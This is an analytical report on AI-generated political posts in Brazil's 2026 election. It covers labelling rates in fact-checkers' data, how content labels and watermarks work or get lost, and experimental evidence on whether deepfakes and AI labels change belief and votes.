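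| Reading | AI posts | Without a label | Share of total | Share of posts added since the last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September | 920 | 549 | 60% | – |
| 24 October | 1,423 | about 768 | 54% | about 44% |
| Final report | 2,563 | about 1,461 | 57% | about 61% |

The unlabelled share changed only slightly in the total, but it changed more among newly added posts. About 44% of the posts that Lupa added between late September and the eve of the runoff were unlabelled, compared with about 61% of those it added afterwards. Rounding in the published percentages could move each figure by about two points, which is too little to explain the difference.

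One explanation is that people labelled more of their posts during the runoff campaign and stopped around the vote. A simpler one is that Lupa's staff confirmed the labelled posts first, because they were the easiest, and left the doubtful ones until after the election. The final 57% is the best single figure for the whole collection because it depends least on the order in which staff checked the posts.

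The share of posts counted as labelled also depends on when researchers checked them. A user can add a label after publishing, and so can a platform if its systems detect AI material. If Lupa recorded labels only when it examined a post, some posts it counted as labelled may have had no label when most people saw them.

### Did official accounts get better at labelling?

Agência Brasil reported at least 37 unlabelled AI posts on official accounts in the 11 days to 26 August. By 28 September there were 75. The daily rate of new unlabelled posts fell from 3.4 in the first 11 days to 1.2 over the next 33 days.

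The August release does not show how many labelled AI posts official accounts had published. If official accounts had published 24.5% of the posts by then, the same share as in late September, their total was about 69, of which 54% had no label. On that assumption, 38 of the roughly 156 official posts added later, or 24%, had no label.

Labelling on official accounts probably improved after August. For the unlabelled share to have stayed the same, official accounts would have to have published about 111 of the 282 AI posts in the August release, or 39%. That is possible, because researchers often start with the accounts that are easiest to find. If the 37 posts were the only AI posts on official accounts in August, the improvement was even greater, from none labelled to about 80% of later posts.

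Campaigns had reasons to be more careful in September. The TSE's 1 September ruling on the Jair Bolsonaro video received wide coverage, and Lupa published its August findings on 10 September. Campaign staff had also had more time to learn the rules. The conclusion that campaigns were more careful is less certain because the backlog of unexamined posts may have contained more unlabelled posts from official accounts.

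Even with better labelling, 75 posts is a lot for candidates and parties, who have the clearest duty to disclose AI. Some posts may have been exempt as graphics or minor image adjustments, but they have lawyers and communications staff who should know the rules.

### Flávio Bolsonaro and the PL before the campaign

Bezerra does not break down the official accounts by party. The clearest party figures come from the Observatório IA nas Eleições, whose 413 items date from before the official campaign. Nearly two-thirds of those items had no AI label, a slightly higher share than in Lupa's September release.

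Flávio Bolsonaro shared 13 items that were misleading or did not disclose the use of AI, the most of any candidate, according to Balduino. The table lists the politicians and parties named in the article.

| Politician or party | Items shared |
|---|---|
| Flávio Bolsonaro, PL, candidate for president | 13 |
| Mário Frias, PL, federal deputy | 10 |
| Romeu Zema, Novo, candidate for president | 5 |
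| Sóstenes Cavalcante, PL, federal deputy | 3 |
| Eduardo Bolsonaro, PL, former federal deputy | 3 |
| PL | 28 |
| Workers' Party (PT) | 4 |
| PSDB, a centre-right party | 2 |

The party figures probably count posts on the parties' own accounts rather than adding up their members' posts, though Balduino doesn't confirm this. The four PL politicians shared 29 items between them, one more than the party's total, and Novo isn't listed among the parties even though its member Zema shared five.

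The PL shared seven times as many of these items as the Workers' Party. The PL is the larger party in Congress, having elected 99 federal deputies in 2022 to the Workers' Party's 68, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. The counts for individual politicians are less reliable because they are so small. Finding a few more items could have put Frias ahead of Flávio Bolsonaro.

Balduino's article includes no reply from Flávio Bolsonaro, the PL or the other politicians and parties it names.

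News reports described the ranking differently. Balduino's headline refers to the misuse of AI, whereas Motta (2026), in *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento*, presents it as a ranking of political deepfake use. Deepfakes that manipulated the image or voice of a public figure made up 81% of the Observatório's items. But the ranking is based on misleading or unlabelled items, so a politician could publish many clearly labelled satirical deepfakes without moving up it.

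The PL showed an AI-made video of Jair Bolsonaro at its July convention. In Brasil de Fato's *Uso de IA por Flávio Bolsonaro antecipa dilemas da Justiça Eleitoral* (2026), a political scientist said the video anticipated the dilemmas electoral judges would face in the campaign. It was a deepfake in Lupa's sense, but according to Jornal de Brasília's *Bomba no TSE* (2026), an entertainment column, the PL had identified it as AI-made.

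### How the Observatório's method differs from Lupa's

The Observatório began as an online repository for the 2024 municipal elections. It aimed to identify possible breaches of the TSE's rules involving generative AI on the main platforms, according to a presentation by Rodrigues (2025). By 2026, Data Privacy Brasil (2026) described a wider task in a submission on the TSE's draft rules: mapping how people used generative AI to produce, amplify or manipulate political content.

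The Observatório used only two categories, satire and disinformation, and classified the 163 items that were not satire as disinformation. Neither category fits an advertisement showing a candidate in front of an AI-made landscape, yet promotion was the most common purpose in Lupa's September figures.

The Observatório's ranking is fair evidence that the PL and its politicians shared more misleading or unlabelled AI material than their rivals before August. It does not show that they used AI more overall, because it seems to leave out most ordinary promotional material. It also does not show what happened during the campaign, when labelling on official accounts probably improved.

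The Observatório found 112 items that altered Lula's image or voice to disparage him and 57 manipulations of Flávio Bolsonaro, close to the 115 and 56 appearances in Lupa's August release. The two projects covered different periods, so the similarity cannot come from counting the same posts, although both may have searched in similar places.

### How labels get onto posts

The Observatório partly blamed missing labels on the platforms, which offer labelling tools but may not be moderating AI material properly. Posts can be labelled in several ways, some of which depend more on the platform than on the author.

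The simplest label is a notice from the author, which may be text in the picture, a spoken warning or a sentence in the caption.

An author can also use the platform's disclosure tool. On Instagram, for example, a user can switch on an AI label before publishing, and the platform then displays its own notice next to the post. This works only if the author is honest and knows the setting exists.

Platforms can add a label automatically if the file contains a record of its origin. The main technical standard for such records is Content Credentials, developed by a group of technology and media companies called C2PA. It works as follows:

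1. The AI generator writes a statement into the file's metadata (information stored alongside the picture or sound) that names the program that made it.
2. The generator calculates a hash, a short code based on the file's contents. Changing even one pixel produces a different code.
3. The company behind the generator signs the statement and the hash with a secret digital key.
4. When someone uploads the file, the platform checks the signature and calculates the hash again. If both match, it knows that the statement is genuine and can show a label.

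An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google adds one, called SynthID, to videos made with Veo. It consists of changes too small to notice, in a pattern that Google's detector can recognise. The pattern can survive moderate compression because it extends across the whole image. But a platform needs the right detector to find it, and many freely available generators add neither a watermark nor Content Credentials.

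### How labels get lost

Suppose a candidate posts an AI video on Instagram with the platform's label. A supporter downloads it and sends it to a WhatsApp group, and someone in the group uploads it to Facebook. The label was attached to the Instagram post, not the video file, so the Facebook copy has no label unless Facebook recognises the video or the uploader adds one.

| Label | Downloading and reposting | Recording the screen |
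|---|---|---|
| Text inside the picture | survives unless someone crops or covers it | survives unless someone crops or covers it |
| Caption | lost unless the user copies it | lost if outside the recorded area |
| Platform's own label | usually lost | lost if outside the recorded area |
| Content Credentials | often lost, because many services remove metadata | lost |
| Invisible watermark | often survives | may survive |

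Text inside the picture is the most useful label for voters because it stays with the video when it is shared and they can read it without extra software, but it is easy to remove on purpose.

Platforms often fail to use the information they receive. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight social platforms with its Content Credentials intact. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test the same year. It published more than 500 AI-made posts on several platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

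Official accounts labelled about 67% of their AI posts, and other accounts labelled about 32%. Labels lost in copying could explain part of this gap. If the other accounts had only copied material that was originally labelled as often as the official posts, copying would have to remove about half of the labels to produce the whole gap.

That is plausible for a single video, but it cannot explain the whole gap. Deepfakes made up three-quarters of the posts on other accounts and an eighth of those on official accounts, so most posts on other accounts were not copies of official ones. Many must have come from people who never added a label, including some who wanted viewers to believe the video. Lupa could separate the two causes by tracing a sample of unlabelled posts to the earliest version it could find and checking whether that version had a label.

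### Do labels change what people believe and share?

Experiments suggest that labels make people somewhat less likely to believe misleading AI images, but have less effect on what they share or how much a message persuades them.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI-made images in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Some labels explained that AI had made the image, and others warned that it could mislead. All the labels reduced belief in the claims. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share the post or engage with it in other ways.

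Brazil's TSE requires a notice about the use of AI, not about whether the content is true. The same notice appears on an invented landscape and a misleading scene, so voters cannot use it to tell which one is misleading.

Labels had even less effect in an experiment on written arguments. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change that shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed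 it, so disbelief cannot explain the result.

A label should matter more for a deepfake than for a written argument, because an argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a video of a confession is worthless as evidence if the confession never happened. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a deepfake of a person admitting to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence, but even some participants who believed them still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt.

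In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labelling a headline as AI-generated made people less likely to believe or share it, whether it was true or false. Labelling a headline as false had about three times the effect.

In 2024, researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people advertisements from fictional candidates and found that an AI notice lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate behind the advertisement. A campaign that expects the same reaction in Brazil has a reason to leave the notice out, especially if it thinks a court case is unlikely.

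Labelling only some posts may also lead viewers to assume that the unlabelled ones are real. When Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), participants rated the false headlines without a warning as slightly more accurate than a control group did. Those warnings were about truth, not AI, so AI labels may have a different effect. Labelling was also partial in Brazil, where about 40% of the AI posts in Lupa's September release and at most 45% of the deepfakes had labels.

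Most of these experiments took place in the United States, and participants usually saw the label because researchers put it in front of them. A Brazilian voter scrolling through dozens of videos could easily miss a small notice, so labels probably had weaker effects in the campaign. But the TSE's public dispute over deepfakes may have made some voters more suspicious of any video with an AI label. An experiment with Brazilian voters could test both possibilities by showing them the same campaign video with no label, with Instagram's standard label and with a large notice inside the picture.

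## What is known about the effect on voters

VigIA's published figures describe what people posted, so they cannot show whether the posts changed any votes. A deceptive post has to get through four steps to do that:

1. **Exposure:** a voter sees or hears it.
2. **Belief:** the voter thinks it is real.
3. **Persuasion:** the voter's opinion of a candidate changes.
4. **Voting:** the voter chooses someone else, or decides to vote or stay at home.

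Lupa did not measure how many voters saw the posts or how the posts affected them. Surveys of Brazilians give a rough idea of exposure, and experiments, mostly in other countries, have tested belief and persuasion. The evidence suggests that many people fail to recognise a good deepfake but few change their vote because of one.

### How many Brazilians saw AI posts

In Cetic.br's *ICT Panel*, a survey of 5,250 Brazilian internet users aged 16 or over, 41% reported daily contact with deepfakes. The survey took place in August and September 2025, a year before the campaign, and the figure covers all deepfakes, not only political ones. Because the figure is self-reported, it leaves out deepfakes that people didn't recognize and may include real videos that they thought were fake.

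Lupa's early collection was a poor match for Brazilians' platform use in the same survey. WhatsApp had the most daily users (91%), followed by Instagram and YouTube (73% each), Facebook (57%) and TikTok (50%). Yet 72% of the AI posts in Lupa's August release came from Facebook, and very few can have come from messaging apps. Since 60% of internet users got information through messaging apps every day, voters may have seen many AI posts on apps that Lupa could hardly search.

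The fact-checker Aos Fatos found at least 50 TikTok videos in which AI-made people posed as voters and backed Lula or Flávio Bolsonaro. The videos had 7.4 million views by 17 August, as Bortolon (2026) reported in *Eleitores gerados por IA fazem campanha no TikTok*. If each viewer saw five of them on average, the videos reached about 1.5 million people, or 1% of the electorate. The AI farms' 58 million views would also come from far fewer people if each viewer saw several videos.

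Exposure is probably very uneven too. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) studied more than 16,000 American voters on Twitter during the 2016 campaign and found that 1% of them accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. If Brazil was similar, a small group of very political users, who are the least likely to be undecided, saw AI posts constantly, while many other voters saw few.

### Can people recognise deepfakes?

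In an August 2026 poll by the firm Indexa, 72% of Brazilian voters considered themselves totally able, or more able than unable, to recognise a manipulated photo, recording or video of a candidate (Fonseca, 2026, *92% dos eleitores rejeitam uso de deepfake contra adversários políticos*). Indexa did not test whether they could.

Cetic.br tested whether respondents could tell if short written claims about health, technology and the environment were true. The test did not use deepfakes. Lupa helped select the claims and checked them. People's confidence in their ability to spot false information did not correlate with their scores. Users aged 60 or over did best, with 25% in the top-scoring group compared with 17% of all users. In Indexa's poll, by contrast, confidence was highest among people aged 35 to 44. The tasks differ, but the result is a good reason to doubt the 72%.

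Tests of whether people can spot deepfakes usually mix them with genuine material, so guessing gets about half the answers right. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) combined results from 56 papers, covering 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, not significantly better than guessing.

People also find it hard to recognise cloned voices. Barrington, Cooper and Farid found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) that listeners identified an AI-made voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. When listeners heard a clone next to the real voice, they thought both belonged to the same person about 80% of the time.

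People are better at spotting deepfakes of famous politicians. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 2,215 participants judged whether speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump were real or fabricated. Participants were more accurate when they could see and hear the speaker than when they only read the words. Deepfakes with an AI-made voice were harder to spot than the same deepfakes voiced by an actor.

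Brazilians have listened to Lula for decades, so many would probably notice a poor imitation, but they don't have that familiarity with a candidate for state deputy. AI tools have also improved since most of these experiments, so the accuracy figures are more likely to be too high than too low for 2026.

Fakes can be either harder or easier to spot outside the laboratory. Participants in these tests know that some clips are fake and pay attention, unlike someone scrolling through a feed. But even if a video looks perfect, a voter can consider who posted it, whether any newspaper reported the event, and whether the event itself seems absurd, such as Lula endorsing Bolsonaro.

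### Do deepfakes persuade more than other false claims?

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made the most direct comparison between deepfakes and other formats in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. They showed invented scandals about the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren to more than 5,000 Americans, as deepfake video, audio or text. Nearly half of those who saw a deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but the audio and text versions were about as convincing.

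This result, often taken as reassuring, is reassuring only about the technology. A format that convinces nearly half its audience of a false scandal can do harm, even if an ordinary headline would have done the same.

People who believe a video is real are also not necessarily persuaded by it. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (2021), Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues gave 7,609 Americans political messages either as ordinary video or as written text. Participants were more likely to believe that the events had really happened when they watched a video than when they read the text, but the format made much less difference to their political attitudes.

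One experiment did find that a deepfake hurt a politician's image. Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake of a Christian Democratic leader joking about the crucifixion. These participants liked the leader less than a control group did, but their opinion of the party did not change. Because the study had so few participants and only one video, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

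Most experiments do not measure effects on voting, but research on ordinary campaign advertising suggests how large they might be. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign and found that the average advertisement moved vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. They measured this soon after people watched the advertisements, and such effects usually fade. A deepfake of a shocking confession could have a larger effect than the average advertisement, but a typical AI post in Lupa's collection probably did not.

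The best evidence from Brazil is a field experiment during the 2022 presidential campaign. For *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura and colleagues paid some WhatsApp users to avoid photos, videos and audio on the app in the weeks before the first round. These users came across fewer of the campaign's false rumours than the control group did, but they were not significantly better at telling true stories from false ones, and their political polarisation did not change significantly.

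This design has an advantage over laboratory studies because it compares Brazilian voters who saw different amounts of misinformation during a real campaign. The result suggests that a few weeks of false images and videos made little difference to most of them, but it cannot rule out small effects. The participants had also already spent years on WhatsApp, and few of the rumours in 2022 involved AI.

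### Effects that do not depend on deception

An AI post can help or hurt a candidate even if every viewer knows it is artificial. The avatar of Jair Bolsonaro at the PL's convention opened with a notice that it was an AI simulation, but the audience still understood that the former president wanted them to support Flávio.

AI makes promotion cheaper, so a campaign can produce a different video for every town or group of voters. This especially helps small campaigns. The benefit may be modest, since a candidate still needs people to watch and rivals have the same tools.

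Ridicule works by associating a candidate with something silly. A voter who sees a candidate dancing in a clown costume may take the candidate less seriously without believing anything false. A rival's supporters can also share the joke without having to defend it as true. There is much less experimental evidence on ridicule than on false scandals.

Repetition makes claims seem more familiar, and people tend to mistake familiarity for truth. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that seeing a fake headline just once made people rate it as more accurate later, even when it carried a warning. There was no such effect for completely implausible statements, so repetition would matter more for a rumour about corruption than for a superhero video.

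Videos of AI-made voters on TikTok repeatedly promoted candidates. In one, a reporter asks several young people who they will vote for, and they all say Lula. In another, an elderly woman explains why she will vote for Flávio Bolsonaro. About 82% of the videos carried some notice that AI had made the people in them, but viewers who saw enough of them could still conclude that a candidate was popular among people like themselves. TikTok also recommended such videos alongside a real street interview. It removed all the videos Aos Fatos had identified.

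Campaigns that use AI openly take a risk, because most voters dislike it. In a Quaest poll, only 21% favoured using AI in the campaign, according to O Dia's *Maioria dos eleitores rejeita uso de IA em campanhas, aponta Quaest* (2026). In another poll, 49.8% wanted a ban on all AI-made candidate videos and advertisements, as Jornal de Brasília reported in *Metade dos brasileiros defende proibição de propaganda eleitoral feita com IA* (2026). Deepfakes were opposed by 84% in an Indexa poll, even when candidates used them for their own benefit.

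Disapproval in a poll does not necessarily lead to lost votes. A month after the convention video, Fonseca reported that Lula's lead over Flávio Bolsonaro in first-round voting intentions had narrowed to 39% against 34%, the smallest gap since May. Many other things happened in that month, so this is not evidence that the avatar helped, but the PL does not seem to have lost much support because of it.

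### Dismissing real recordings as fake

Once voters know that AI can imitate anyone, a politician caught on a real recording can call it a deepfake. Researchers call the benefit of this excuse the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport. Thousands of people were there, and many filmed the crowd.

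Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran experiments with more than 15,000 Americans for *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned about a politician's scandalous remarks, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. This claim increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but it was largely ineffective when they had watched a video of it.

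Video may offer less protection now, because the researchers collected their data before AI could easily make convincing clips. Audio is a more obvious weak point. If a Brazilian candidate were heard discussing a bribe in a leaked WhatsApp voice message, the candidate could call it a clone, and experts would have no lip movements or visual background to examine.

In the best-documented Brazilian cases from 2026, people presented fakes as real rather than dismissing real recordings as fake. The electoral rules could still help someone who falsely claims a recording is fake, because a judge can require the person who posted it to prove it is real. A journalist with the original file could do that, but an anonymous source might have to come forward or let the recording be taken down until after the vote.

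General suspicion can do damage even when no politician encourages it. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to part of a sample of 2,005 people in Britain. More viewers were left uncertain than were deceived, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

Real political posts far outnumber fakes, so most of what a suspicious voter rejects as fake will be real, as with a detector run on ordinary posts. If 20 of 1,000 videos are deepfakes and a voter judges 60% of each kind correctly, the voter recognises 12 deepfakes but also rejects 392 genuine videos. Few people, however, examine every video so suspiciously.

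### The dispute over how much AI matters

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Their main argument is that the internet already offered far more false content than people wanted, and that most of those who consume it already agree with it. They think better fakes add little because crude ones already met that demand.

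Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half of the 78 cases, collected from elections around the world, were not meant to deceive. For the other half, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

Others consider the danger obvious. Robson Carvalho, a political scientist at the University of Brasília, told Correio Braziliense (2026) that political science has firmly established that false content benefits the candidates who use it, because many people do not question what they receive. In an interview for Ferreira's *AI accelerates misinformation, threatens democracies, survey warns* (2026), Tardáguila of Lupa said that using AI to mislead voters threatens democracies. The article reports that fact-checks involving AI rose worldwide from 160 in 2023 to 578 in 2025.

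Carvalho's claim is stronger than the experiments support. False content can make people believe in a scandal, but there is little evidence that it regularly wins votes. The growth in fact-checks does not show an effect on voters, because it measures only how often fact-checkers found AI fakes.

Events after the runoff partly support the sceptics. The most serious falsehood of those weeks, that the two extra hours of voting had changed the result, relied on a document with distorted figures, not a deepfake. Powerful allies and a real controversy helped it more than a realistic video could have. The story of a rigged election even spread on Italian social media, according to Capoccia, and Donald Trump repeated it. Bolsonaro's own campaign had also asked for more voting time because of heavy rain.

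The sceptics' argument is weaker when an election is close. In a runoff, each voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a net switch of just over half the margin would reverse the result. The table assumes 120 million valid votes.

| Winning margin | In votes | Net switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 600,000 | just over 300,000 |
| 1 point | 1.2 million | just over 600,000 |
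| 2 points | 2.4 million | just over 1.2 million |
| 5 points | 6 million | just over 3 million |

In 2022 Lula won by 1.8 points, or about 2.1 million votes, so fewer than 1% of voters could have reversed the result by switching.

Suppose 40% of voters saw deceptive AI posts, half of those voters believed one, 5% of the believers changed their opinion of a candidate, and half of that last group changed their vote. Then 0.5% of voters, or 600,000 people, would have changed their vote because of the posts. These rates are guesses, and halving any one of them would halve the result.

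The direction of the switches matters just as much. If all 600,000 moved to the same candidate, the margin would change by one point. If 60% moved one way and 40% the other, the net switch would be 120,000 and the margin would change by 0.2 points. Both camps used AI in 2026, so some of the effects must have cancelled out.

Under these assumptions, deceptive AI posts could decide an extremely close runoff but not one with a margin of several points. Effects on turnout are unlikely to change this conclusion much, because voting is compulsory for most Brazilian adults.

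Experiments cannot easily show whether effects this small exist. Detecting a change of half a percentage point in vote choice with the usual reliability would take about 157,000 people in each of two groups, and even the advertising study had only 34,000 participants in total. A much smaller experiment that finds no significant effect can rule out a large shift in votes, but not a small one that would matter in a close race.

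The runoff result does not settle the dispute either, because nobody can observe the same election without AI. Lula was the main target of AI attacks and won, but he might have won by more without them, or they might have angered his supporters into campaigning harder. A Bolsonaro victory would have been equally ambiguous, since the economy, the candidates' records and months of ordinary campaigning also influenced voters.

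Damage to trust is even harder to detect in a vote count, because a voter who no longer believes any video may still vote as before. More than 58% of Brazilians believed that AI would influence votes in the election (Schelp, 2026, *Mais de 58% dos brasileiros acreditam que IA vai influenciar voto*). That belief could give the losing side's supporters a reason to reject a fair result, even if AI changed almost no votes.

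In Cetic.br's 2025 survey, conducted before the campaign, 48% of internet users distrusted information from traditional news outlets always or most of the time, and 39% felt the same about official information and public media. Asking the same questions again would show whether distrust had grown. Separating the effect of AI from that of Bolsonaro's refusal to concede would be much harder and require interviewing the same people before and after the election about what they had seen.
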